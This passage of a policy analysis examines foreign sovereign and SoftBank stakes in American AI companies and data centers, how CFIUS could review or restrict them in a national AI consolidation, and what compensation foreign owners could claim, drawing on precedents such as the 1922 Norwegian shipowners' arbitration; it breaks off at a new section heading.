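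Amodei still opposed large training clusters in the Gulf, for much the same reasons as Aschenbrenner, but he thought a purely financial stake would give a Gulf government no control over machines. He did worry that the prospect of investing again in later funding rounds could give investors soft power over the company. He planned to raise what he could without conditions and to refuse if the investors asked for any.

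Anthropic seems to have kept to this so far. None of the Gulf funds has a known board seat, and the company has announced no large training site in the region. But it has had plenty of other investors to choose from, so nobody has really tested whether it would refuse.

### xAI inside SpaceX

The Gulf investors MGX, QIA, Oman's sovereign wealth fund and the Saudi company Kingdom Holding took part in xAI's $6 billion funding round in December 2024. MGX and QIA also joined a $20 billion round in January 2026, and Humain put $3 billion into it. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI with its own shares a month later. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion.

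The merger of xAI and SpaceX left the Gulf investors with much smaller percentage stakes. Humain had paid $3 billion for about 1.3 percent of xAI, and that stake became roughly a quarter of one percent of the combined company. Before the merger, Musk held nearly four-fifths of SpaceX's votes through shares with extra voting power. SpaceX has since gone public, which makes it easier for the funds to sell their shares.

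| Company | Investor | Amount paid | Share | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SoftBank | $64.6 billion | About 13% | Preferred shares; no power to appoint directors |
| OpenAI | MGX | Not published | Probably under 3% | No known board seat |
| Anthropic | MGX | Not published | Roughly 1.5–3% | One vote per Class A share; founders hold 50.1% of the general vote |
| Anthropic | Mubadala | About $500 million | Up to 1.7%, if it kept its shares | No votes when bought |
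| Anthropic | QIA, GIC, Temasek | Not published | Not published | Probably Class A shares |
| SpaceX, through xAI | Humain | $3 billion | About 0.25% | Small minority; Musk controls the vote |
| SpaceX, through xAI | MGX, QIA | Not published | Not published | Small minorities; Musk controls the vote |

MGX does sometimes help run a company. For example, it owns 15 percent of TikTok's American joint venture and has a seat on its board. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also have many foreign shareholders, but the largest state among them is probably Norway, whose oil fund owns a little over 1 percent of each.

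### Who owns the buildings?

In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX announced Stargate, a venture to spend $500 billion over four years on American AI data centers. The four were to be its first shareholders, with SoftBank responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations. But "Stargate" became a label for separate sites with different owners. A company called Crusoe built the first data center, in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle leases and OpenAI uses. An investor with a share in the original venture therefore does not necessarily own part of a particular data center.

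SoftBank's largest planned site is in Ohio. Singh reported that its energy company, SB Energy, is to build, own and operate an eight-gigawatt complex at the PORTS-Pike campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. If all eight gigawatts were IT power, the complex would be eight times the size of the cluster planned in Abu Dhabi. SoftBank has also bought DigitalBridge, an American investment manager whose funds own large parts of data center companies such as Vantage and Switch. Most of the money in those funds belongs to other investors, but DigitalBridge decides how to vote the shares.

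MGX also owns stakes in data center companies. In October 2025 it joined an arm of the American investment firm BlackRock and other partners, including Nvidia and Microsoft, in a deal to buy Aligned Data Centers, which had about 5 gigawatts of capacity built or planned, for about $40 billion. The buyers have completed the purchase and committed another $5 billion to expand Aligned, according to Varghese. MGX's first fund also owns part of Vantage's North American business, according to *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Vantage is building Stargate sites in Wisconsin and Texas, so MGX has invested in both the landlord and the tenant at those sites.

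Some of this investment is a condition of getting American chips. In May 2025 the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centers "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE. The Commerce Department reportedly tied the first chip licenses to matching Emirati investment, dollar for dollar. A gigawatt of AI data center costs about $50 billion with its chips, so matching the UAE's five-gigawatt campus would take about $250 billion. MGX's entire first fund, at $49 billion, would pay for about one gigawatt.

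The wording of the promise makes it easier to keep, because "finance" covers loans and "invest in" may cover buying existing companies. The $40 billion for Aligned went to its previous owners and added no machines, whereas the $5 billion for expansion should add some. However, if the UAE built as much in the United States as at home, each gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would be matched by one fully subject to US government orders.

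### How leases and loans give investors a hold on a site

Developers usually put each large data center into its own project company. Suppose a site costs $10 billion, and the project company borrows $7.5 billion and raises $2.5 billion from shareholders, $1 billion of it from a Gulf fund. The fund has supplied a tenth of the money but owns 40 percent of the company. It would probably also have a contractual veto over a sale, new borrowing or a change of main tenant. The lenders would have a claim on the building and perhaps the chips, and could take over the company if the tenant stopped paying rent. A list of OpenAI's shareholders would not include any of these stakes or rights.

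Whether a consolidation would need outside consent depends on how much has to change. If OpenAI ran the project's jobs on a site it already rents, it would probably need no one's consent. If it transferred the lease to a new company or to the government, the landlord and the lenders would often have to agree. They would have little reason to refuse a tenant as reliable as the US Treasury, but they could ask for something in return.

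Anthropic relies heavily on compute that other companies own. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) reports that one financing company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company carries about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Another company has leased Anthropic 401 megawatts in Kentucky for 20 years. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists $417 billion of future leases for compute and infrastructure. A government that bought Anthropic would also take on these lease payments. It is hard to know how much of the debt behind the leases foreign lenders hold, because loans and bonds change hands without public notice.

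SoftBank has raised $10 billion through a loan linked to its OpenAI shares. The lenders have no direct claim on the shares, as Singh explains, but if the shares lose enough value, SoftBank must put up more cash or repay early. A forced merger that put a low value on OpenAI might therefore drain cash from SoftBank just when it was supposed to be paying for construction in Ohio.

### Votes and the next funding round

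These investors could not vote down a consolidation. At Anthropic, the founders and a board mostly chosen by the trust could approve a merger even if every sovereign fund objected. At OpenAI, SoftBank and Microsoft together own only a little over a third of the shares, and the Foundation picks the directors. At SpaceX, Musk would decide.

Nor would they all want to stop one. MGX owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, so a merger of the three would swap three holdings for one, and MGX would mainly care about the exchange rate. SoftBank has nearly everything on OpenAI. It might welcome a project built around OpenAI, and would have good reason to fight one built around Anthropic. (The US government's power to review such investments, and the claims investors could bring after a takeover, are separate matters.)

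Investors have more influence before they pay. According to SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to invest up to $40 billion, part of which it planned to pass on to others. It could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish converting to a more conventional company by the end of the year. OpenAI finished converting in October, and SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion of its share in December. The condition can't fully explain the conversion, since OpenAI wanted it anyway and Microsoft and the two attorneys general also shaped it. But SoftBank had set a deadline for it despite being unable to appoint a director. Similarly, $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion investment depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone.

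This influence is greater when a company needs more cash, and OpenAI needs a lot. It took in $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $10.9 billion, according to the Chinese business writer 小账本大生活 (2026), in *孙正义人生最后一场豪赌，OpenAI能让他再封神吗？* Internally, OpenAI forecasts spending up to $278 billion more than it takes in from 2026 to 2030, and its stock market listing has been delayed to 2027 or later.

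Anthropic needs far less from any one investor. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that it had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. According to 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026), the listing raised another $81 billion and a concurrent private share sale $26 billion, though some of that may have gone to existing shareholders. Anthropic's compute commitments come to roughly $800 billion, so it will eventually need more money, but it can now raise it on the stock market. As a result, the soft power that worried Amodei in 2025 is much weaker.

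Shareholders also can't withdraw their money from a company by selling their shares. If MGX sold its Anthropic shares, another investor would own them and Anthropic would keep its cash. A large sale would push the share price down, so Anthropic would have to issue more shares to raise the same amount in its next round.

SoftBank may run short of money before it loses interest in investing. It borrowed much of what it paid OpenAI. It arranged a $40 billion bridge loan in March 2026 and paid the last $10 billion with foreign-currency bonds sold in September, according to 每日经济新闻's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). Lenders were still willing that month, when SoftBank sought a $10 billion loan for OpenAI and got $11.87 billion, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*. By 20 November, when SoftBank's shares fell as much as 16.58 percent in a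 day, lenders were clearly more nervous, and the cost of insuring its debt had reached its highest level since 2022. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder, says he regrets having had too little money to invest after the crash of 2000 and doesn't intend to let that happen again, but that may depend on his lenders.

### How much planned spending depends on this money

SoftBank and the Gulf fund MGX supplied about a quarter of OpenAI's $122 billion round, with $30 billion from SoftBank and perhaps $1 billion to $3 billion from MGX. The round leaves $156 billion of OpenAI's $278 billion shortfall uncovered, or $191 billion if Amazon's conditional money never arrives. To maintain their share, SoftBank and the Gulf funds would have to provide another $40 billion to $50 billion by 2030. That looks difficult for SoftBank on its current credit, whatever the US government does.

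An estimate for the whole industry in 2026 takes more guesswork. Gulf investors perhaps put $10 billion to $25 billion into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and they and SoftBank perhaps put $10 billion of their own money into new American data centers. With SoftBank's $30 billion, that makes $50 billion to $65 billion. Early in the year, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion on capital projects, mostly for AI, and Oracle, SpaceX and the specialised cloud companies may have added $150 billion. On these figures, the foreign money equals 6 to 8 percent of the roughly $800 billion in planned spending.

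If the $10 billion for new data centers supports $30 billion of debt, about $40 billion of construction depends on it, and the total share rises to between 10 and 12 percent. On the other hand, much of what the funds paid Anthropic has not yet been spent on machines and is still in the bank.

A government that wanted a single project could replace the $50 billion to $65 billion a year in foreign investment, which is about 6 percent of the American defense budget and far less than the trillions Aschenbrenner expects Congress to pay. But investors could stop paying as soon as they expected a takeover, while Congress might need months to approve the money. OpenAI could probably keep its existing machines running in the meantime on the cash it has already raised. Construction sites that rely on new payments, like the one in Ohio, would slow down first.

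## What can CFIUS do in a consolidation, and what can it not do?

SoftBank and the Gulf funds need the US government's permission for some purchases. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can delay a foreign purchase of an American business, attach conditions to it, or send it to the president, who can forbid or undo it. None of these powers transfers a company or its chips to the government. CFIUS could change who owns the AI companies and what rights the foreign owners have, but a national project would need another law to get the compute.

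### The committee and the deals it covers

President Ford set up CFIUS in 1975. Its powers come from section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which a president might also use to direct computing time through priority orders. Congress exempted section 721 from the act's expiry dates, so CFIUS would continue if the rest of the act lapsed. Under the statute (govinfo, *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4565*), the Treasury secretary chairs the committee, and the other voting members include the attorney general and the secretaries of defense, state, commerce, energy and homeland security. They all serve the president, so CFIUS would not be independent of a president who wanted a single AI project.

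The committee can review any merger or purchase that could give a foreign person control of an American business. Control doesn't begin at a fixed percentage. Under the regulation in eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, it is the power to decide important matters, such as selling the main assets, merging, ending large contracts or dismissing senior managers, even if the investor never uses that power. The regulation gives examples with invented companies:

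| Foreign stake | Rights that come with it | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Can terminate significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | Can veto the dismissal of senior executives, among other things | Yes |
| 13% | One of seven directors, plus standard minority protections | No |
| 20% | Irrevocable agreement to stay passive, plus two standard protections | No |

SoftBank has about 13 percent of OpenAI but can't appoint a director, so on the public facts it does not control the company. The Abu Dhabi funds MGX and Mubadala have smaller stakes. CFIUS would probably look at them together, since under the regulation it must consider whether several investors belong to the same foreign state.

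The standard protections include a veto over the sale of all or nearly all of a company's assets. A foreign fund could therefore block an AI company from selling its assets to a national project without counting as controlling the company. A veto over a merger is more likely to count as control, because the definition of control includes decisions about mergers.

CFIUS also covers some smaller stakes, but only in businesses that deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Lawyers call these TID businesses, for technology, infrastructure and data, a term whose definition FindLaw reproduces. A minority stake in one of them is a "covered investment" if it gives the foreigner any of the following:

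- access to technical information that isn't public;
- a seat on the board, an observer's place there, or the right to nominate someone;
- a say, other than by voting shares, in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data.

Financial information doesn't count as technical information, so SoftBank can value its OpenAI shares every quarter without triggering this rule.

The leading AI companies are probably TID businesses, because they collect information about their users' health and finances, and several of them design advanced chips. Data center companies are less certain to qualify. The regulation's list of critical infrastructure includes data centers at the landing stations of submarine cables but has no general category for AI data centers. CFIUS might therefore lack authority over a Gulf fund's one-third stake in a company that only rents out a building in Texas, provided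 the fund did not control the company.

### Passive stakes and compulsory filings

An investor with 10 percent or less of a company's votes is exempt from the control rules if it holds them "solely for the purpose of passive investment." According to CustomsMobile's *§ 800.243 Solely for the purpose of passive investment*, the investor must not intend to exercise control, have any of the rights that define a covered investment, or act inconsistently with being passive. An investor that negotiates the right to appoint even one director loses the exemption.

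The rules on minority stakes include an example, reproduced by CustomsMobile, in which a foreign investor buys 7 percent of a TID business on the open market as a passive investment. CFIUS cannot review that purchase. It probably cannot review MGX's purchase of Anthropic shares at the November listing either, if MGX received only ordinary shares and no side agreement.

Most filings are voluntary, but parties must file when a foreign government indirectly acquires a large stake in a TID business. eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* requires that the investor acquire at least 25 percent of the votes in the business and that a single foreign state hold at least 49 percent of the investor. No Gulf fund seems to hold anywhere near 25 percent of a leading AI company. A fund could easily reach 25 percent of a data center's project company, but the parties would have to file under this rule only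 if that company was a TID business.

SoftBank isn't state-owned, so this rule doesn't affect it. A separate rule requires private investors to file for some deals involving critical technologies. Since late 2020, this filing requirement has depended mainly on whether the American company would need a license to export the technology to the investor.

### From filing to decision

The parties can file a declaration, usually of no more than five pages, and the committee must respond within 30 days. It may clear the deal or ask for a full notice. A full notice starts a review of up to 45 days. An investigation of up to 45 more days follows if the committee sees an unresolved risk, and normally also if a foreign government would gain control. The chair can add 15 days in extraordinary circumstances, and the president then has 15 days to decide, so the process can take up to 120 days from the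 start of the review.

Reviews can last much longer. The clock starts only when the committee accepts the notice as complete, and it pauses during a lapse in government funding. The parties can also withdraw and refile with the committee's permission, which gives everyone more time to negotiate.

When CFIUS negotiates with the parties to a deal, it usually seeks a mitigation agreement, a set of binding conditions that reduce the risk enough for the deal to proceed. One department leads the negotiation and enforcement of the agreement. The conditions must address a risk that arises from the deal itself. If the committee can't resolve the risk, it refers the deal to the president, who can suspend or prohibit it. He must first find credible evidence that the foreign investor might threaten national security, and conclude that most other laws would not give him adequate power to deal with the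 threat. Courts cannot review those findings.

Companies file voluntarily because clearance protects a deal from later review. The committee can reopen a cleared deal only if a party gave it false or incomplete information, or if a party seriously breached a mitigation agreement and no other remedy would be adequate.

### Deals that nobody submitted

CFIUS can challenge a covered deal even after it closes if the parties never obtained clearance. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, bought the American video app Musical.ly in 2017 without filing. CFIUS opened a review two years later, and in August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. ByteDance sued, and successive administrations did not enforce the order. Creating the joint venture in which MGX now has a stake took more than five years and a separate act of Congress. Enforcement worked more as the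 law intends in the smaller case of Grindr, a dating app that another Chinese company had bought without clearance and sold in 2020 under pressure from CFIUS.

The main limit on forced sales comes from *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S* (2014). Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought several wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon in 2012 and notified CFIUS only afterwards. President Obama ordered it to sell them. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the government had denied Ralls due process. The law firm Hunton's *DC Circuit Finds Buyers in Transactions Under Exon-Florio Review Are Entitled* explains that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence against it and given it a chance to respond. Classified evidence can stay secret, and the president still makes the final decision.

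Debevoise's *CFIUS Review Requires Due Process* (2014) pointed out that the Ralls ruling's effect on most deals was unclear, because buyers generally file before closing, when they don't yet own anything. SoftBank and MGX already own their shares, so their position is much more like Ralls's. A president who ordered them to sell would probably have to give them the unclassified part of his case and read their reply. That might take some weeks, but it would not prevent the order.

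### What falls outside the committee's authority

CFIUS reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, and a data center in Abu Dhabi isn't an American business. CustomsMobile's *§ 800.301 Transactions that are covered control transactions* gives the example of a foreigner buying an American company's branch located entirely abroad, which CFIUS can't review. If G42 bought Oracle's local operation at Stargate UAE, CFIUS normally couldn't review the purchase, though the Commerce Department could still use export controls.

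CFIUS also lacks authority over most new construction in the United States. A foreigner who finances a plant, hires the staff and buys the equipment separately has not acquired an existing business. Buying an empty warehouse isn't acquiring a business either, but buying the warehouse with its staff, customer list and software is. Separate rules cover land near ports, military bases and other sensitive government sites.

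By this logic, SoftBank's plan to build in Ohio from scratch would probably fall outside the main review, while CFIUS could examine the purchase of Aligned Data Centers by MGX and its partners, at least if MGX gained control. The UAE has promised to match its own data centers with ones in the United States, and CFIUS can review less of that investment the more of it goes to adding new machines rather than buying existing data centers.

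Under the Treasury's 2020 rules, on govinfo, a foreign loan to an American business also isn't a covered deal by itself, even if the company's assets secure it. The committee will consider the loan only if a default or something similar makes it likely that the lender will take over, or if the loan comes with rights typical of shareholders, such as a seat on the board. A Gulf bank could therefore lend billions to a data center without a review, but need one later if the tenant stopped paying rent and the data center's owner defaulted.

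Foreign investors in an American-run fund are exempt from CFIUS's rules on minority investments if they have no control over the fund and no access to technical information. That exemption may no longer cover DigitalBridge's funds, because the fund's manager can't be foreign and SoftBank now owns DigitalBridge.

Section 721 also does not let the government take over a company. Even a forced sale only requires the foreign investor to sell its interest. The president could hope that a federal agency would buy it, but the agency would need money and authority from elsewhere. CFIUS could not act against an AI company with no foreign investors, however strongly the company opposed the project.

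### Known reviews of AI investments

The statute makes filings confidential. Officials can disclose them to Congress, in court, or with the parties' consent, but they can't publish them. Some reviews have become public through company filings and press reports, but outsiders often can't tell whether CFIUS cleared a deal or never saw it. The size of the Gulf stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic isn't enough to show whether CFIUS reviewed them, because a review may depend on private agreements about information or board access.

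The case closest to frontier AI involved G42 and Cerebras, a California company that designs very large AI chips. In 2024 G42 was Cerebras's main customer and planned to buy $335 million of its shares. The companies filed with CFIUS, and the review delayed Cerebras's planned stock market listing. They changed the deal so that G42 would get only nonvoting shares, and Cerebras announced in March 2025 that the committee had cleared it. G42 could keep buying Cerebras's computers and, as a shareholder, could share in any profits.

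Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the Biden administration had made Prosperity7, a fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, sell its shares in the chip start-up Rain AI after a CFIUS review. Prosperity7 had led a $25 million investment in Rain AI, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also backed.

CFIUS has reviewed several SoftBank deals. To buy the American investment firm Fortress for $3.3 billion in 2017, SoftBank reportedly had to give up day-to-day control of the firm. In 2019 CFIUS cleared a $2.25 billion investment in Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit, by SoftBank's Vision Fund, which had Saudi and Abu Dhabi money. SoftBank later sold a majority of Fortress's equity to Mubadala's group. That deal also went through CFIUS, but Fortress's managers kept the right to appoint most of the board.

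These cases are few, and they are probably unrepresentative because a review that causes trouble is more likely to reach the press. Still, they suggest that the committee cares more about votes, control and access than about who gets the profits. A national project could include investors who share in the profits without having those rights.

### The fast track for trusted investors

Current policy makes it easier for Gulf money to enter the United States. In February 2025 President Trump issued the America First Investment Policy, which called for closer scrutiny of Chinese investment and a fast track for allies and partners that "avoid partnering with United States foreign adversaries," as quoted in HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). The policy welcomed passive investment, and the law firm Pillsbury notes that it included sovereign wealth funds in the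 fast track. It also proposed to keep adversaries away from sensitive technology such as AI by strengthening CFIUS's authority over new construction, which would need Congress's help.

Under the fast track, called the Known Investor Program, investors who file often would give the committee detailed information about themselves in advance, so that a later review could concentrate on the terms of the deal. The Treasury announced the program in May 2025 and published proposed criteria in February 2026. The policy referred to "specified allied and partner sources" (quoted in Mondaq's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program*), but the criteria are not formally limited to particular countries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). According to Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor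 Program*, an investor would need a history of filings, a clean compliance record, and limited ties to adversary countries in its ownership, management, staff and supply chain.

In September 2026 the program was still a pilot. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official in charge, expected it to go live early in 2027, according to The National's *US expects to roll out fast-track foreign investment programme next year* (2026). He said the program would not formally change the review timetable, though he hoped reviews would go faster. The participants are confidential, so the public doesn't know whether MGX, Mubadala or SoftBank is among them.

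A trusted investor may have less trustworthy partners. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* describes a case in which the committee flagged one German company's bid for another because the buyer belonged to a Chinese investment firm and the target had operations in the United States. The program's criteria, like the chip deals, would give Abu Dhabi's funds a reason to limit their ties to China. In a consolidation, the program would be useful mainly as a source of information. If the funds took part, the government would already have records of who owns some of the AI companies' largest foreign shareholders before it asked those shareholders for anything.

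### A lasting veto over U.S. Steel

Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel is the strongest evidence that CFIUS can do more than block or approve a deal. The Japanese company agreed to buy U.S. Steel in December 2023 for about $15 billion. CFIUS could not agree on a recommendation, and President Biden prohibited the deal in January 2025. President Trump ordered another review, during which the idea of a "golden share" emerged, according to Fortune (2025). On 13 June he allowed the purchase on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement, and it closed five days later, 18 months after it was announced, according to Hunton's *Nippon Steel Completes Acquisition of US Steel Under National Security Agreement*.

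The government paid nothing for a single preferred share in U.S. Steel. The share lets it appoint an independent director, and U.S. Steel needs its consent to close or idle existing plants or to reduce the investment that Nippon Steel promised, according to Value the Markets' *Nippon Steel finalizes $15B takeover of US Steel*. These consent rights amount to a veto, although S&P Global (2025) describes them as if the government could close plants or move the headquarters itself. Nippon Steel promised to invest nearly $11 billion by 2028 and to give U.S. Steel a mostly American board. The companies did not publish the agreement.

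The veto has already mattered. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The commerce secretary reportedly told the company that the president would use the golden share to prevent this, and U.S. Steel reversed its decision. (If a foreign investor had such a share, the CFIUS regulation might well count it as control, since it lists "a special share" among the means of control.)

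The government might be able to get a golden share in an AI company this way. Suppose SoftBank offered OpenAI another $30 billion in return for a board seat. That would probably be a covered investment, and the committee could require, as a condition of approval, that OpenAI get the government's consent before moving compute abroad or merging with another company. Some conditions would be only weakly related to a risk from SoftBank's seat, but the parties might accept them anyway. Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel sued over Biden's decision, but put their case on hold once a deal looked possible.

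OpenAI could also refuse to give the investor a board seat and take the money as a passive investment, which would leave CFIUS with nothing to approve. Nippon Steel didn't have that choice because it wanted to buy all of U.S. Steel. The government is therefore most likely to get a golden share when a foreign investor wants control, which none of the leading AI companies is offering. The government can also get shares without CFIUS when it has something else to trade. In August 2025, it converted grants to the chip maker Intel into a stake of about 10 percent.

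A golden share like the one in U.S. Steel would let the government stop an AI company from selling its machines or moving them overseas, and perhaps from training in a foreign data center. But even a golden share would not bring any compute into the project. To make the company run the project's jobs, the government would need a right to computing time. Nippon Steel's agreement is not known to include a comparable right to steel.

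### Could a review hold up a merger?

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic merged by exchanging shares, with OpenAI valued at $852 billion, as in its spring funding round, and Anthropic at $1.76 trillion, as in its November listing. OpenAI's shareholders would get about a third of the new company, and SoftBank's 13 percent of OpenAI would shrink to about 4 percent of the merged company. In a pure exchange of shares, an investor's percentage of the merged company is the average of its percentages in the two old ones, weighted by their values, so it can't be higher than the larger of the two. MGX, which has shares in both, would therefore not get closer to control either.

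New rights are more likely than new shares to trigger a CFIUS review. Section 721 covers a change in a foreign investor's rights if the change could bring control or the kind of access that defines a covered investment. Clearance of an earlier minority stake gives little protection against a later review. In an example in the 2020 rules, an investor gets clearance to buy 5 percent of a company with access to technical information, then buys another 5 percent with the right to appoint a director, and CFIUS can review the second purchase too. If SoftBank demanded a director in the merged company as compensation for its smaller percentage, that could trigger a new review.

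The merger terms might convert SoftBank's preferred shares into ordinary shares. CFIUS may consider the rights an investor would gain from a conversion when the conversion is imminent or the investor controls its timing. The practical effect depends on whether the new shares would have real voting power.

CFIUS could review a joint venture like the one Aschenbrenner imagines if an American AI company contributed its business and SoftBank contributed cash in return for vetoes over the budget and major contracts. It could not review the venture if the American partner contributed only land and equipment that don't amount to a business. The project could therefore raise foreign money for new data centers more easily than it could bring foreign partners into an existing AI company.

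CFIUS would cause only a modest delay if the president wanted the merger. His appointees could clear it within the first 45 days, or the companies could avoid a review by giving foreign shareholders no new rights. But if the companies arranged the merger by themselves, a department that disliked it could press for a full investigation and ask for concessions.

### Keeping investors passive, or making them sell

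CFIUS could help a project most by limiting what foreign shareholders learn and decide. Before approving a new investment, it could require the investor to take nonvoting shares, as in the Cerebras deal, or to make an irrevocable promise to stay passive. It could also keep foreign-appointed directors away from technical work. A project doing classified work would face separate Pentagon rules on foreign ownership. One arrangement those rules allow is a proxy agreement, in which American citizens with security clearances vote the foreign owner's shares.

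CFIUS would have difficulty forcing a sale, because its authority depends on whether the investor holds the kinds of rights that concern it. If MGX has only ordinary shares in Anthropic and no special access, its stake is probably not a covered transaction, in which case CFIUS can't make it sell. CFIUS usually can't force the sale of a stake it has already cleared, either. The remaining targets are investors who received significant rights and never filed, and a fund with good lawyers would try hard to avoid that position.

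SoftBank would be the most consequential target. If the president found a covered deal that SoftBank had never submitted and ordered it to sell its OpenAI shares, someone would have to buy a stake worth about $100 billion. A hurried sale would probably lower the price and, like a merger on poor terms, could leave SoftBank short of cash for its Ohio site. The government would do better to threaten a sale and then let SoftBank keep its shares if it gave up the rights that worried the government, because SoftBank could then keep paying for construction in Ohio.

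## What could foreign investors claim if the government took over?

The US government can usually take a foreign investor's property, but it has to pay unless the owner is an enemy in wartime. American shareholders have the same right to payment, so foreign ownership adds almost nothing to the price of a takeover. If the government bought both OpenAI and Anthropic at their 2026 valuations, SoftBank's stake in OpenAI and MGX's in Anthropic would account for about 5 or 6 percent of the bill, but those shares would cost the same if Americans owned them. Some foreign owners can also bring claims outside the American courts, and their governments may take up the dispute.

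### Friendly owners and enemies

The leading American case began in August 1917, when the government's Emergency Fleet Corporation requisitioned the large ships under construction in American yards. Two of them were for a Russian shipping company. The government valued the company's rights at about $1.4 million, but the company claimed $4 million. By the time it sued in 1924, Russia had a Soviet government that the United States did not recognize. The Court of Claims dismissed the case under a law that opened the court only to foreigners from countries where Americans could sue the government.

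The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931). It held that the company was an "alien friend", a foreigner whose country was not an enemy, and that the Fifth Amendment entitled it to the full value of what the government had taken. This right did not depend on how Russia treated American property. The ruling came more than 13 years after the requisition and let the company pursue its claim, but it did not set the amount.

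The U.S. Code's *Aliens' privilege to sue* still contains the condition that initially blocked the Russian company's claim, and it now applies to the Court of Federal Claims. The company overcame the condition because the 1917 requisition law gave owners a separate right to sue. Without a similar provision in the law behind an AI project, a Gulf fund might first have to prove that Americans can sue its government in that country's courts. The fund could probably avoid this requirement by holding its shares through an American company.

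The Fifth Amendment protects "private property", but Mubadala and the Qatar Investment Authority belong to foreign governments. No court seems to have decided whether a sovereign wealth fund's shares qualify. They probably do, since the Supreme Court held in 1984 that a landfill owned by a Texas city counted as private property when the federal government took it.

Enemy owners have no right to compensation if the government takes their property. The Trading with the Enemy Act (on govinfo) lets the president transfer foreign-owned property to a federal agency, though Congress has since limited this power to wartime. Friendly foreign owners keep their right to compensation even if the government uses the act against them, as the U.S. Supreme Court said in 1947 in a case about shares in an American company held in a friendly foreigner's name.

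### The Norwegian ships

The closest precedent for a consolidation comes from the same 1917 requisition. Norwegian investors had been ordering ships from American yards since July 1915 because the war had made ships scarce. The Fleet Corporation's order covered 437 steel ships, and at first it was unclear whether the government wanted to own them or only use them. In October the government told Fridtjof Nansen, who led Norway's negotiators, that it would keep the ships and compensate the owners.

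The US government then failed to pay. Bryn, Norway's envoy in Washington, claimed $15.6 million in December 1919. He still had no reply six months later, as he complained in *The Norwegian Minister (Bryn) to the Secretary of State*. In 1921 the two governments agreed to send 15 claims to three arbitrators in The Hague. The sums below are mostly from the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Norwegian Shipowners' Claims* (1922).

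| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Norway's final claim, without interest | $13,223,185 |
| The same claim, with interest | About $18 million |
| American offer | $2,679,220 |
| Award, including five years' interest | $11,995,000 |
| American payment, February 1923 | About $12.24 million |

The main dispute was about what counted as property. The United States argued that it had taken only unfinished ships and materials, and did not owe the Norwegians for their lost contracts. The tribunal held that the contracts were property too, along with the plans and the nearly $2.5 million that the buyers had already paid the shipyards. The owners of three ships that the yard had never begun to build received $205,000 each.

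The American offer was only slightly more than the buyers had paid in. The award was about four and a half times the offer, because the tribunal used the contracts' market value in October 1917, after ship prices had risen steeply. It refused to reimburse some late buyers in full for what they had spent at speculative prices.

The same difference would matter a great deal to SoftBank. At the end of September 2026 it valued its OpenAI shares at $45 billion more than they had cost, and it would lose that gain if it were only refunded what it paid. Foreign owners could also cite the award if the government took over a lease on an unfinished data center or an order for chips that Nvidia hadn't delivered.

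The tribunal accepted that the United States could requisition the ships in wartime, but objected to its keeping them after the peace treaty of June 1919, when it had already returned ships to some other owners. Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, rejected this reasoning in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to President Harding*. He thought that a government that paid for property could keep it as long as it saw fit. The disagreement would matter for an AI project that began in a crisis and continued afterwards.

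The American arbitrator refused to attend the announcement of the award, and Hughes called the award "confused, poorly reasoned". He still advised President Harding to pay. Refusing to pay would hurt American efforts to make other countries respect arbitration. It might also reopen an argument that Norway had agreed to leave out, based on a 1783 treaty clause that still protected Norwegians and forbade the seizure of their goods for any public purpose. The United States had itself argued against Spain that similar wording banned even seizures with compensation.

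When the United States paid the award in 1923, it said in an accompanying note that it would not accept the award as a precedent, according to a newspaper summary in Papers Past, New Zealand's online archive. The United States objected that the tribunal had placed a heavier burden on a government that requisitioned neutral foreigners' property.

American courts soon accepted part of the tribunal's view of contracts. In 1923 the Supreme Court refused to compensate a company that lost its contracted supply of cheap steel when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's output. The next year it ruled for a company that was buying a ship the government requisitioned, because the Fleet Corporation had taken over the company's contract and used it. A foreign customer that loses its AI service because the project needs the chips resembles the steel buyer and would probably get nothing from the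 government. But a foreign-owned company could expect payment if the government took over its data center lease, as it took over the ship buyer's contract.

### Twenty-three years over General Aniline

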